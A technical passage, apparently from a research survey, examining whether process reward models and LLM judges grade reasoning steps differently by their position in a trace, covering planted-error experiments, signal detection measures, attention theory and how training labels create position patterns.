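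That looks like a position effect in two of the three judges, but each solution received only one error, so early and late errors come from different solutions. The errors that o4-mini caught also had a higher density of mathematical symbols than those it missed (0.235 versus 0.139). If later steps contain more algebra, detection would rise along the trace even if position had no effect.

A better experiment would make several copies of each solution, plant one error at a different depth in each, and compare the copies. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) used this kind of pairing, with three judges each assessing five versions of the same 720 solutions. The versions differed in the kind of error, but the same method would work for depth.

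Even then, the error would not be quite the same at each depth. Some kinds can't occur at the start. A circular argument, one of the error types that Song and colleagues planted, has to return to an earlier step. Numerical slips are easier to place at different depths. In *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025), a slip cut the solver's accuracy by about 60% whether it came at step 2, 3 or 4. But that experiment measured whether the solver recovered from the slip, not whether a grader noticed it.

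Planted errors may also be recognisable by their wording. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, studied benchmarks in which a judge has to find the faulty step in an AI agent's log. They trained a simple word-frequency classifier that reads each step without seeing the others. On one benchmark, it found the planted error in all 311 logs from one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 logs from another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found the error in 58.8% of the first system's logs.

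On a second benchmark, a similar classifier located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of the errors agents made themselves. GPT-4.1 located 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. A depth effect measured on planted errors may therefore not hold for natural ones, particularly if the grader was trained on planted errors. A judge can also score well on some benchmarks by guessing from position. In the second agent system, the final step was faulty in 52.1% of logs, so a judge could get more than half of them right by always choosing the final step.

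### Padding, reversing and cutting

Padding inserts harmless text before the judged step, which moves it deeper without changing it. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Igoe, Grand and colleagues ran a version of this test on scientific evidence. They placed one persuasive experimental result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten and kept the other nine results, all neutral, in the same order. The model then gave the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Since all four lists had the same contents and length, the probability should have been the same each time.

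In most of the models, how much the result counted depended on its position, though the direction of the effect varied. Igoe and colleagues measured the bias in decibans, a logarithmic unit for odds. For a classifier they had trained, the result counted for 1.01 decibans more in first place than in later places, enough to raise a 50% probability to about 56%. For Claude Opus 5 it counted for 0.27 decibans less, and GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear effect. In one model, the result counted equally in first and last place and less in between, so comparing only those two places would have missed the effect.

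These were lists of evidence, and no published study seems to have applied the same test to the steps of a derivation. Xu and Gao came closest, with a control on judges they had fine-tuned to find faulty steps. They added a neutral sentence to every step before the error, and accuracy didn't fall. This lengthened the text before the error but didn't change the faulty step's number. It is also hard to say what counts as neutral in a reasoning trace. Song and colleagues count redundant steps as faults, so a grader could reasonably mark the padding down and then judge the rest of the solution more harshly.

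Reversing the steps of a trace keeps every word and moves the first step to the end. It also puts conclusions before their reasons, so a score may drop only because the input looks strange. The middle step of a trace doesn't move. BiPRM, a process reward model that scores traces in both directions, was designed to improve scoring and doesn't isolate an order effect.

Cutting the trace just after the judged step tests whether later text affects the score, while the step's number and everything before it stay the same. But later steps can contain real evidence about the judged step. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that a plausible step may look suspicious only when its consequences appear further on. A grader that accepts a faulty step in the cut version and rejects it in the full one may have used that evidence properly. A better sign of bias would be a sound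 step whose score drops because of an unrelated mistake further down.

Mittal and Arike tested both cut and full solutions, but in different tasks, so their results don't isolate the effect of cutting. In the experiment described above, the judge saw nothing after the step in question. In another, it read the whole solution and had to name the faulty step. GPT-4.1's false alarm rate on intact material was 11.4% in the first and 54.9% in the second. The second task gives the judge many more chances to be wrong, so the higher rate doesn't show that later text had an effect. If false alarms were independent and occurred at 11.4% of steps, the judge would wrongly flag about 79% of intact solutions with 13 steps, the median length.

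Xu and Gao ran the opposite test, adding text after the error. In one agent system, planting the error also made the agent's written reasoning stop at the faulty step, so they filled the gap with plausible reasoning about the task. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, used as judges without special training, lost 4.2 and 9.0 points of accuracy. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels had been almost perfect, but they lost between 31 and 99 points. The fine-tuned judges had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped, which a test on the original logs could not reveal.

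*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes (the solution up to a given step) instead of single steps, so planting an error also changes the correct label of every later step. Under labelling standards like this, only the altered step and those before it are suitable for comparing with the original.

### Regression on position

Regression needs no new traces. The researcher takes existing verdicts and estimates how they vary with position among steps that are alike in other respects. For a grader that calls each step sound or unsound, a typical model is

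log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ · position + β₂ · log(length) + effects of step type and difficulty,

where p is the probability that the grader calls the step sound. Fitting the same model to expert labels shows how much of β₁ reflects real differences in soundness.

Murugaboopathy, Daoud and Jerzak (2026), in *LUCID*, set up this comparison for 594,690 steps from PRM800K, with GPT-5-mini as the grader. They sorted the steps into six types, including setup, computation and verification. Their version of the data lacked difficulty ratings, so they gave every problem the same rating, and the difficulty control had no effect. This matters because harder problems may have longer solutions and more unusual late steps.

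The regression doesn't settle how large the position effect is, and the raw rates are easier to interpret than its coefficient. GPT-5-mini called 92.4% of steps sound in the first fifth of the trace and 59.9% in the last fifth, while the experts called 89.7% and 92.1% sound. Yet the published coefficient for position in GPT-5-mini's verdicts is 0.04, which is close to zero. Differences in step type are unlikely to explain this discrepancy, since the gap between grader and experts also widens among computation steps alone, from 2.5 to 34.4 points.

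Step length needs a control because it can affect scores directly, and the direction varies by grader. *CoLD* (2025) treats length as raising a PRM's score regardless of the quality of the reasoning. GPT-5-mini showed the opposite tendency: its approval rate for steps of more than 200 characters was about 30 points below the experts'. If late steps tend to be longer, a grader that favors long steps will look lenient toward the end of a trace, and one that penalizes them will look strict.

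The quality of the whole solution is harder to adjust for. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) compared proofs that models wrote with different amounts of help. The first error came an average of 23.7% of the way through in the setting with the lowest average score, and 31.4% in the setting with the highest. Late steps with no earlier errors therefore come disproportionately from better solutions. This selection effect is stronger in PRM800K, because its labelers usually stopped at the first error. Comparing steps within the same trace removes differences between solutions, but it doesn't remove differences between opening and closing steps.

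### Strictness and discrimination

Suppose that one of these methods shows a grader catching more errors late in the trace. It may have become better at telling sound steps from faulty ones, or it may simply reject more steps of every kind. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators and psychologists later adopted, separates the two. It needs two rates: hits, the share of faulty steps that the grader calls faulty, and false alarms, the share of sound steps that it calls faulty. Then

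d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.8) = 0.84 and z(0.08) = −1.41. Signal detection theory assumes that each step produces some level of suspicion and that the grader rejects any step above a threshold. It also assumes that suspicion follows one normal curve for sound steps and another of equal width for faulty steps. The distance between the two curves, d′, measures discrimination, which is how well the grader separates faulty steps from sound ones. The position of the threshold is c, and a lower value means a stricter grader.

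| | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 50% | 80% |
| False alarms | 8% | 35% |
| d′ | 1.41 | 1.23 |
| c | 0.70 | −0.23 |

In this invented example, accuracy on faulty steps rises by 30 points while discrimination (d′) falls slightly. A benchmark that tested only faulty steps would show a large improvement toward the end. On real traces, where about nine steps in ten are sound, overall accuracy would fall from about 88% to 67%. The small drop in d′ is weak evidence that discrimination got worse, because the plain average of accuracy on faulty and sound steps rises slightly, from 71% to 72.5%. The safest reading is that strictness changed a lot and discrimination hardly changed.

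Among Mittal and Arike's judges, DeepSeek-V3.1 caught 94.7% of planted errors and GPT-4.1 caught 82.7%, but their false-alarm rates were 29.6% and 11.4%. By the same calculation, both have a d′ of about 2.15, so DeepSeek caught more errors only because it was stricter. o4-mini discriminates better, with a detection rate of 92.0%, a false-alarm rate of 10.4% and a d′ of 2.66. Mittal and Arike don't break false alarms down by position, so the rise in detection along the trace could reflect either better discrimination or greater strictness.

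Researchers also seem able to change strictness deliberately. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) describes a way to make a step-by-step verifier stricter or more lenient by altering its internal activity. The wording of the prompt matters too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) compared three prompts for a judge of flawed explanations and limited false alarms when choosing the best one for detecting missing premises. Comparisons between early and late steps need the same precaution.

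When a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, so researchers have to adjust the counts slightly. Estimates are also unstable for a grader that approves nearly everything. PRMs produce scores rather than verdicts, so researchers have to choose a threshold to convert one into the other. A simpler measure for PRMs is how often a random sound step scores higher than a random faulty step from the same part of the trace. This share is the area under the ROC curve, and it doesn't depend on a threshold.

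### Why the problem is the unit, not the step

Steps from the same problem share its wording, its difficulty and often the same wrong turn. If a grader misunderstands one geometry problem, it may misjudge twenty steps for one reason. Counting them as twenty separate observations makes the results look more certain than they are. For an average over problems with m steps each, the variance increases by a factor of

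1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between errors within a problem. With 20 steps per problem and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, and the standard error is 2.6 times as large as the simple formula suggests.

Murugaboopathy and colleagues found an even larger difference. With 1,000 expert-labelled steps, clustering by problem made the standard errors in their regressions 3 to 3.5 times as large, so the steps provided about as much information as 80 to 110 independent ones. The usual remedies are clustered standard errors or a bootstrap that resamples whole problems, as Xu and Gao did with tasks. Clustering by trace isn't enough when the data contain several solutions to each problem. PRM800K has about eight per problem in the version Murugaboopathy and colleagues used.

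Grouping doesn't always widen the uncertainty. When every problem supplies both early and late steps, the problem's general difficulty affects both and partly cancels out of the comparison. This is another advantage of planting errors at several depths in the same solution.

### Step number or share of the trace

Absolute position is a step's number in the trace. Normalised position is its place on a scale from 0 to 1, so step 6 is at 0.75 in an eight-step trace and at 0.25 in a 24-step trace. Choosing one measure over the other can lead to opposite conclusions about the same grader.

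Suppose a grader catches 90% of errors in eight-step traces and 60% in 24-step traces, regardless of where the error occurs. Half the traces are of each length, each has one error, and the errors are spread evenly across steps. Detection is then a constant 75% when plotted by normalised position (the step number as a fraction of trace length). When plotted by step number, it is 82.5% through step 8 and 60% afterwards, because only the long traces have later steps. This drop could be mistaken for fatigue. If detection really does fall after step 8, however, plotting by normalised position blurs the fall, because step 8 is the end of a short trace but only a third of the way through a long one.

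Normalised position can also hide a change in the mix of short and long traces. Murugaboopathy and colleagues divide each step's index by the number of steps. If the index starts at 0, a four-step trace has steps at 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and none in the final fifth. Their counts are consistent with this, with 169,941 steps in the first fifth and 48,217 in the last. Part of the difference between the first and last fifths may therefore be due to solution length rather than step position. Plotting traces of similar length separately would show how much.

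Cutting or padding a trace can help separate the effect of a step's number from that of its normalised position. Cutting a 12-step trace after step 6 moves that step's normalised position from 0.5 to 1, and adding 12 neutral lines to the end of the original trace moves it to 0.25. The step's number stays the same, so if its score changes in either case, the grader is responding to something else. This test works only for graders that read the whole trace. A PRM that scores each step from the earlier text alone has no access to the trace's final length, so its scores can follow normalised position only through clues in the problem or the steps so far.

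## What a left-to-right model has read when it scores a step

Most process reward models are language models adapted to output scores, so they read from left to right. Their computation for a piece of text depends only on that text and what came before it, so a step's score can't reflect anything written later. It is less certain whether reading this way also gives extra weight to the opening, despite several theorems on the subject.

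### Causal masking

A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers and revises that list in a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets a token take in information from other tokens. For token i, the model computes a raw score z_ij for each token j and converts these scores into weights that add up to 1:

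A_ij = exp(z_ij) / [exp(z_i1) + … + exp(z_ii)]

The sum stops at token i because the causal mask gives every later token a weight of zero. Language models learn by predicting the next token, and without the mask they could copy it. The mask applies in every layer, so information from a later token can't reach an earlier one, even indirectly.

Lightman and colleagues read each step's score after the step's last token. In the earlier five-step solution to 2(x − 3) + 10 = 16, which has a sign error in step 2, the score for step 1 depends only on the problem and the first line, and the score for step 2 only on the problem and the first two lines. Deleting or replacing steps 3 to 5 leaves both scores unchanged. For the same reason, a single pass over the whole solution gives the same scores as five separate passes that each stop at the step being scored.

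The solution ends with x = 10, which fails a simple check because 2(10 − 3) + 10 is 24, not 16. A person who noticed this would go back and look for the mistake. A PRM of this kind can use the failed check to lower the score of step 5, but not the score of step 2. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) describes PRM scoring as "one-directional" for this reason.

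The PRM scores step 1 with the least context and the last step with the most. Early scores aren't necessarily worse, since a first step usually needs only the problem statement, while a last step may rest on ten earlier results. Having less context is a disadvantage when an early step's fault, such as a poor choice of variable, shows only in later steps. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) adds a second reading of the steps in reverse order, and reports that the forward reading works better on late steps and the reverse reading on early ones.

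### Graders that read everything first

A prompted grader usually gets the whole solution before it writes anything. In Zheng and colleagues' setup, the critique comes after the last step, so the grader can reject step 2 because the final answer is wrong. The causal mask still keeps steps 3 to 5 out of the model's internal representation of step 2, but the verdict on step 2 comes from later tokens that can draw on every step.

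The two kinds of grader also differ in how far the judged step is from the verdict. For a PRM, the judged step is always the most recent text. For a prompted grader that immediately answers with the number of the first faulty step, step 1 is farthest from the verdict and the last step is nearest. If models give more weight to recent text, the PRM would rely too much on the current step and too little on its premises, while the prompted grader would overlook early steps. A grader that restates each paragraph before judging it, as QwQ-32B-Preview does in Zheng and colleagues' example, may avoid some of this because the restated step is close to the verdict.

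### How attention can build up at the start

Even if every token spreads its attention evenly, the first token gains influence as layers accumulate. With four tokens, the fourth draws 25% from each in the first layer. In the second layer it again draws equally on all four, but tokens 2, 3 and 4 now already contain some of token 1. Multiplying the weights through gives these shares of the original tokens in token 4:

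| Layers | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| 3 | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved a general version of this result in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*. In a network made only of attention layers with bounded weights, the first token's share approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, regardless of the text. The proof relies on the attention formula giving every allowed token a weight above zero. Restricting each token to a window of recent tokens slows the approach to 100% but doesn't stop it.

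Positional encoding, which gives the model each token's position, works against this because the common methods tend to favour nearby tokens. The decay mask subtracts m(i − j) from the raw score, so a token's weight falls with its distance. Rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates the numbers that determine the raw score by an angle that depends on position. Wu and colleagues found that RoPE has a similar but gentler effect when the model relies on the slowest rotations.

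With a decay mask, the cumulative weight of a token x places back after t layers is, up to constant factors,

C(t + x, x) · e^(−xm),

where C(t + x, x) is the binomial coefficient, which counts the routes through the layers. Distance lowers the weight along each route, but there are more routes to distant tokens. The expression peaks at about x = t/(e^m − 1). With m = 0.5, the peak is about 18 tokens back for t = 12 and about 37 back for t = 24. Deeper networks therefore look further back, and stronger decay pulls them toward recent text.

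To test this, Wu and colleagues trained small networks to find the label of a queried item among eight item–label pairs. The right pair was equally likely to be in any position. Deeper networks were more biased towards early positions, and both encodings reduced this bias. Some networks were most accurate at the two ends and least accurate in the middle, a U-shaped pattern called "lost in the middle". This happened only in networks that used a positional encoding and had trained on data favouring the first and last positions. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* reports the U-shape without stating these conditions, though it names training data as one cause of position bias.

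### Why real models do not collapse onto the first token

The theorem leaves out residual connections, which nearly all transformers have. With a residual connection, a layer adds its result to a token's existing numbers instead of replacing them. This preserves a direct copy of each token, which favours the most recent text.

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) added these connections to the calculation in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* and compared the results with trained models. They measured how much a small change to each input token altered the model's next-token prediction. Influence was often greatest at the start and end of the text, and it did not concentrate on the first token alone. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between predicted and measured influence was 0.62 for the attention-only theory and 0.09 for theirs,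 on a scale where 1 is the length of the text.

Some of this pattern exists before training. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, found a U-shape in a 24-layer Qwen2 network with random weights, and removing RoPE made almost no difference. But Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, showed that neither the causal mask nor residual connections alone guarantee a U-shape for every set of weights and every kind of data. These results are compatible because training can change the pattern a random network starts with.

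Influence also doesn't measure accuracy, because a token can have a large effect on a grader's output and still lead it to the right verdict. Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work, and Chowdhury does not claim that the measure predicts whether a model retrieves the right information.

A PRM's input normally starts with the problem, not step 1, so an advantage for early tokens would mostly help the grader use the problem statement. If the U-shape carried over to step scores, the grader would catch a late step more easily when it contradicts the problem or the previous line than when it contradicts a line in between. The serial position curve in human memory suggests the same prediction for a different reason. There is almost no text between the problem and step 1, so any such weakness should grow along the trace.

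### Memory tasks and the T5 comparison

Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, trained models from scratch on tasks from memory psychology. In free recall, the model saw a list of 64 randomly chosen nouns and had to produce all of them in any order.

GPT-2 and Llama models, which use causal masks, recalled the lists almost perfectly, so their primacy showed mainly in where they started recalling, which was usually the first item. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one item at a time and has no attention mask, also started at the beginning and recalled early items best. T5 showed no primacy. It recalled items about equally well across the list and was about equally likely to start anywhere. Its encoder can use information from the whole list when processing each item, although T5 still writes its answer one token at a time.

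This comparison suggests that reading in one direction contributes to primacy, but T5 differs from the other models in more than its reading direction. A fairer test would train the same network with and without the causal mask. Also, when any order is acceptable, starting with the first item is not a mistake.

The training task also affected recall. Models trained to recall only the last one to seven items showed recency. Training on both tasks together gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped recall curve, while Llama still recalled nearly everything but tended to start from either end. A PRM is trained on a different task from these two, so its training could strengthen, weaken or reverse any preference it inherits.

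### Does the mask make primacy unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026), in *Bias by Necessity*, argue that it does. They define the "positional privilege" of position j, written Φ(j), as the total attention that it receives from itself and all later positions, summed over layers. Their Lemma 1 states that this total always falls from one position to the next. For one layer and two positions j < k, the difference is

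Φ(j) − Φ(k) = [A_jj + … + A_(k−1)j] + [(A_kj − A_kk) + … + (A_nj − A_nk)].

The first bracket is the attention that j receives before k appears, which can't be negative. The second compares how much attention j and k receive from position k onward. The published proof drops the second bracket, which is valid if later tokens attend equally to both positions, but the lemma doesn't assume this. If they attend more to k, the second bracket is negative and can outweigh the first.

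Three tokens are enough for a counterexample:

| | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From token 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| From token 2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 |
| From token 3 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Total received | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.05 |

These weights satisfy the causal mask and the lemma's other assumption, but token 2 receives more attention than token 1, so the lemma is false as stated.

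The first token still receives more attention than the last in every layer. It can attend only to itself, so it gives itself a full unit of attention. The last token receives attention only from itself, and receives less than a full unit because it also attends to the earlier tokens. But this difference is weak evidence of which token has more influence on the output.

The paper bases its claim that primacy is unavoidable on Theorem 1, which concludes only that some reordering of some input changes the output. The paper defines primacy using the absolute size of the change, so a model that always favoured the last item would also count as having a primacy bias. The proof also assumes from the start that the output depends on position. The theorem therefore shows at most that order can matter, not that models favour the first item.

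The paper's anchoring theorem gives a lower limit on how much information an earlier number must pass to the answer, and puts it at 3.2 nats (a unit of information) for a typical model. That limit can't hold for a grader that answers only "correct" or "incorrect", because such a verdict can carry at most ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

Wu, Guo and Yiu also tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, by placing an irrelevant number in one of eight sentences before a numerical question. On average, the number had more effect when it came earlier. This result doesn't depend on the faulty proof and is evidence of primacy in those models on that task, but other models may behave differently.

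### The same mask, opposite biases

The test by Igoe and colleagues described earlier gives a more direct answer. It varied the position of one persuasive result among nine neutral ones. Five of the seven models tested came from the same base model, Qwen3-30B-A3B. The bias, in decibans, is the model's belief when the persuasive result came first minus its average belief when that result came fourth, seventh or tenth.

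| Model | How it gives its probability | Bias toward first place | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 classifier | Score read from the final token | +1.01 | 0.82 to 1.22 |
| Qwen3 | States it immediately | +0.69 | 0.21 to 1.18 |
| Qwen3 | After written reasoning | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.30 |
| Ibis0 | States it immediately | +0.18 | 0.10 to 0.26 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | After reasoning | −0.03 | −0.29 to 0.23 |
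| Claude Opus 5 | After reasoning | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.18 |
| Ibis0 | After written reasoning | −0.27 | −0.34 to −0.21 |

Igoe and colleagues trained the Ibis0 versions to give accurate probabilities. In four models, the result moved belief most when it came first. The Ibis0 version that reasons in writing has the opposite bias, although it shares its base model and causal mask with the classifier, so the mask alone doesn't determine the direction of the bias.

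The classifier is the most relevant version to step scoring because it is built much like a PRM. Igoe and colleagues replaced the part of the model that produces words with one that outputs a single number. Zheng and colleagues made a similar change to build their PRM, which scores each step at the line break after it. The classifier also had the lowest average squared error of the three Ibis0 versions, so good overall accuracy doesn't rule out an order effect. But it is only one model. The cause of its larger bias is unclear because it differs from the other Ibis0 versions in both its training objective and its output.

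Written reasoning shifted the bias away from first place by 0.49 decibans in Qwen3 and 0.45 in Ibis0. The interval for Qwen3 barely excludes zero (−0.96 to −0.01), and the interval for Ibis0 is much narrower (−0.54 to −0.36). In Ibis0, the shift turned a small preference for first place into a small preference for later places. PRMs that write a critique before scoring might therefore show less primacy than those that score directly, but this experiment didn't include any.

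### From lists of evidence to steps

In that experiment, the model reads ten results that all bear on one hypothesis, then gives the probability that the hypothesis is true. A PRM scores step 10 on whether it follows from the problem and the first nine steps, and may need only one of those steps to decide. The closest equivalent test for a PRM would keep the judged step fixed and move the premise it relies on. For example, a solution could establish at line 1, 4, 7 or 10 that n is even, with neutral lines elsewhere, and then wrongly treat n as odd at line 11. If the PRM detected the contradiction less often when the premise was at line 4 or 7 than at line 1 or 10, that would be evidence of a lost-in-the-middle effect in step scoring.

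Adding padding to the start of the solution, while keeping the premise directly before the judged step, would show whether the amount of earlier text matters by itself. Both tests would need a matching set of sound steps, to show whether a change in scores reflects how well the PRM tells sound steps from flawed ones or only how strictly it scores. No published study seems to have moved a premise in this way to test a PRM.

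## Position patterns in the training labels

PRMs are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, which is lowest when the score equals the share of positive labels among steps that look alike to the model. If a step's content doesn't show whether it is correct, the PRM can therefore use the step's position as a clue, estimating that position from the amount of earlier text. Suppose that 90% of training labels at step 1 are positive, but only 35% at step 10. A PRM that fits this data well would give a completely unclear step a score of about 0.9 at step 1 and 0.35 at step 10.

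### Where the human labelers stopped

Lightman and colleagues used labels only up to the first incorrect step. This kept the labeling effort low and simplified the comparison with outcome supervision, because the step labels for a failed solution then add only the location of its first mistake to what the outcome label already provides.

Labelers annotated PRM800K in two phases. In phase 1, which supplied about 5% of the labels, they rated several alternative next steps at each point. A negative label didn't end the task. The solution normally continued from a step labeled positive, or from one the labeler wrote if all the alternatives were bad. In phase 2, labelers rated the steps of ready-made solutions, and the task ended at the first negative label.

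When labeling stops at the first error, more of the labeled errors fall at early steps. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of being wrong if all the steps before it are sound. The position of the first error then follows a geometric distribution, as *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) notes. The first error comes at step 1 in 10% of solutions, at step 5 in 6.6% and at step 10 in 3.9%. But only 39% of solutions have a label at step 10, so the share of negative labels there is still 10%, as it is at every position. Stopping early therefore provides no basis by itself for a PRM to score late steps differently.

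Real solutions vary in quality, however. If half have a 20% error rate per step and half have 5%, the weaker ones drop out sooner, and the share of negative labels falls from 12.5% at step 1 to 7.6% at step 10. A PRM trained on these labels could learn to score later steps higher.

The choice of solutions has the opposite effect. In phase 2, Lightman and colleagues mostly selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from their current PRM. Only 13.2% of the phase 2 solutions were correct. A wrong answer means there is a mistake somewhere, so the longer such a solution goes without one, the more likely the next step is to contain it. If every solution had ten steps, each with a 10% chance of error before selection, and 13.2% of the selected solutions were correct, the share of negative labels would rise from 13% at step 1 to 28% at step 10.

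These two effects may largely cancel out. In the version of PRM800K that Murugaboopathy and colleagues used, the experts approved nearly the same share of steps in the first and last fifths of the trace. A greater concern is that in phase 2, a step at position 10 is labeled only if the labeler accepted the nine steps before it. The training data therefore include almost no steps that follow a mistake, but the PRM has to score such steps when developers use it on complete solutions.

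### Steps after the first error

Some developers label every step after the first error as wrong. *AutoPRM* (2024) describes annotators who looked for the first significant error, after which all steps counted as incorrect. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* effectively follows the same rule, on the grounds that later steps inherit the error and their individual correctness is ill-defined. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses the same rule in a formal definition but acknowledges that a later step needn't depend on every earlier one. For example, a proof that mishandles its first case may still handle an independent second case correctly.

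Other developers judge later steps individually. In *BioPRM* (2026), which covers laboratory protocols, an early error doesn't automatically make the unchanged steps after it wrong. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, judges a later step by how it uses the error. If an early step falsely reports a dog bark, a later step that only restates the situation can be correct, but one that relies on the bark to choose an answer is wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) applies a similar rule to models that revise their own work, marking a step wrong if it builds on the mistake and correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a sound new approach.

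Discarding the later steps, as *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) does, avoids the question.

The choice between these rules can create a position pattern by itself. The table shows the share of negative labels if each step has a 10% chance of introducing a new error, regardless of earlier steps.

| Rule for steps after the first error | Step 1 | Step 5 | Step 10 |
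|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| Judged individually | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Discarded | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Under the all-wrong rule, a grader that used only the step number could get 66% of the labels right in ten-step traces, compared with 59% for one that marked every step correct. Training on such labels therefore rewards a PRM for scoring steps more strictly toward the end of a trace.

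Developers also disagree about what counts as the first error. *LeanPRM* (2026) derives its labels from a formal proof checker and marks the first unjustified step, whereas ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the solution's validity. *LeanPRM* suggests, but does not test, that this difference is why its grader often flags an earlier step than ProcessBench lists. These early flags rose from 158 to 236 to 379 over three checkpoints of one training run. The labelling rule stayed the same throughout, so it does not easily explain why most of the increase came in the last 50 of 1,332 updates.

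### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a rule for later steps into the score itself. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, trains a model to estimate h(t), the probability that the solution enters a wrong state at step t if it hasn't already done so. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer. The probability that the solution is still on track after step t is

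S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)].

No factor can exceed 1, so S(t) never rises. The reward for an individual step is log[1 − h(t)]. For the earlier five-step solution with a sign error in step 2, a model might give these values:

| Step | h(t) | S(t) | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.950 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.095 | −2.30 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.086 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.077 | −0.11 |
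| 5 | 0.05 | 0.073 | −0.05 |

S(t) follows the all-wrong rule, since steps 3 to 5 stay below 0.1 although each follows from the line before. The step reward penalises little besides step 2. A developer who used S(t) as a step score would also see the score fall from step to step in sound solutions. If h is 0.02 at every step, S is 0.98 after one step, 0.82 after ten and 0.55 after thirty.

For a failed solution, the training data mark the first wrong state and record that the final answer is wrong. Later steps have no labels. They affect training only through a term that pushes S(T), the value after the last step, toward zero, and this term has little effect once the model is confident about where the solution went wrong. After that point, the values of h are therefore mostly extrapolation, much like the scores of a PRM trained on PRM800K.

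The method depends heavily on the location labels. When choosing from 128 solutions to each MATH problem, it picked a correct one 56.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary PRM. Its accuracy fell to 38.2% without the location labels and was 47.6% with a tenth of them. Zhang, Shan and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data, so these locations came from rollouts, not from people.

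### What a rollout label estimates

Suppose that a model, the completer, finishes a solution K times from the step in question, and that each completion independently reaches the correct answer with probability p. If C of them succeed, the estimate is

p̂ = C / K, with standard error √[p(1 − p) / K].

A soft label is the fraction of a step's K completions that reach the right answer. With K = 8 and a true success probability of p = 0.5, its standard error is 0.18, so estimates from about 0.15 to 0.85 would be unsurprising. Halving the error takes four times as many completions. A hard label counts the step as good if at least one completion succeeds, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With K = 8, a step with only a 10% chance of leading to the right answer is labeled good 57% of the time. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses this model of the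 noise and finds that positive labels are least reliable when they rest on few successes.

More completions give a better estimate of p, but p still measures this completer's chance of success, not the step's correctness. The completer may repair a faulty step or make a mistake after a sound one. In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared hard labels with human labels from PRM800K. Agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5% across seven completers. When they stopped counting completions that succeeded by openly correcting the step, agreement rose for every completer, by up to 10 percentage points. This suggests that self-correction causes a good part of the false approvals.

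### The same slip, early and late

The more of the solution is left to write, the more chances a completer has to repair a mistake. Suppose that a 12-step solution contains the slip 7 × 8 = 54 at either step 2 or step 11. At each remaining step, the completer has a 10% chance of noticing and fixing the slip, and a 3% chance of making a new mistake that it never repairs. With n steps left, the chance of a correct answer is

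- after a sound step, p = 0.97ⁿ
- after the slip, p = 0.97ⁿ × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Step | Steps left | p | Expected successes out of 8 | Standard error of p̂ | Chance of a good hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step 2 | 10 | 0.74 | 5.9 | 0.16 | over 99.9% |
| Slip at step 2 | 10 | 0.48 | 3.8 | 0.18 | 99.5% |
| Sound step 11 | 1 | 0.97 | 7.8 | 0.06 | over 99.9% |
| Slip at step 11 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 56% |

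Hard labels mark the early slip as correct almost every time and the late one about half the time. The gap between the soft labels for sound and faulty steps is 0.26 at step 2 and 0.87 at step 11. With eight completions, the early slip would get a soft label at least as high as a sound step's about a fifth of the time. A PRM trained on either kind of label would learn to score early mistakes too leniently. Soft labels would also train it to score sound steps higher later in the solution, since the labels for sound steps rise from 0.74 at step 2 to 0.97 at step 11.

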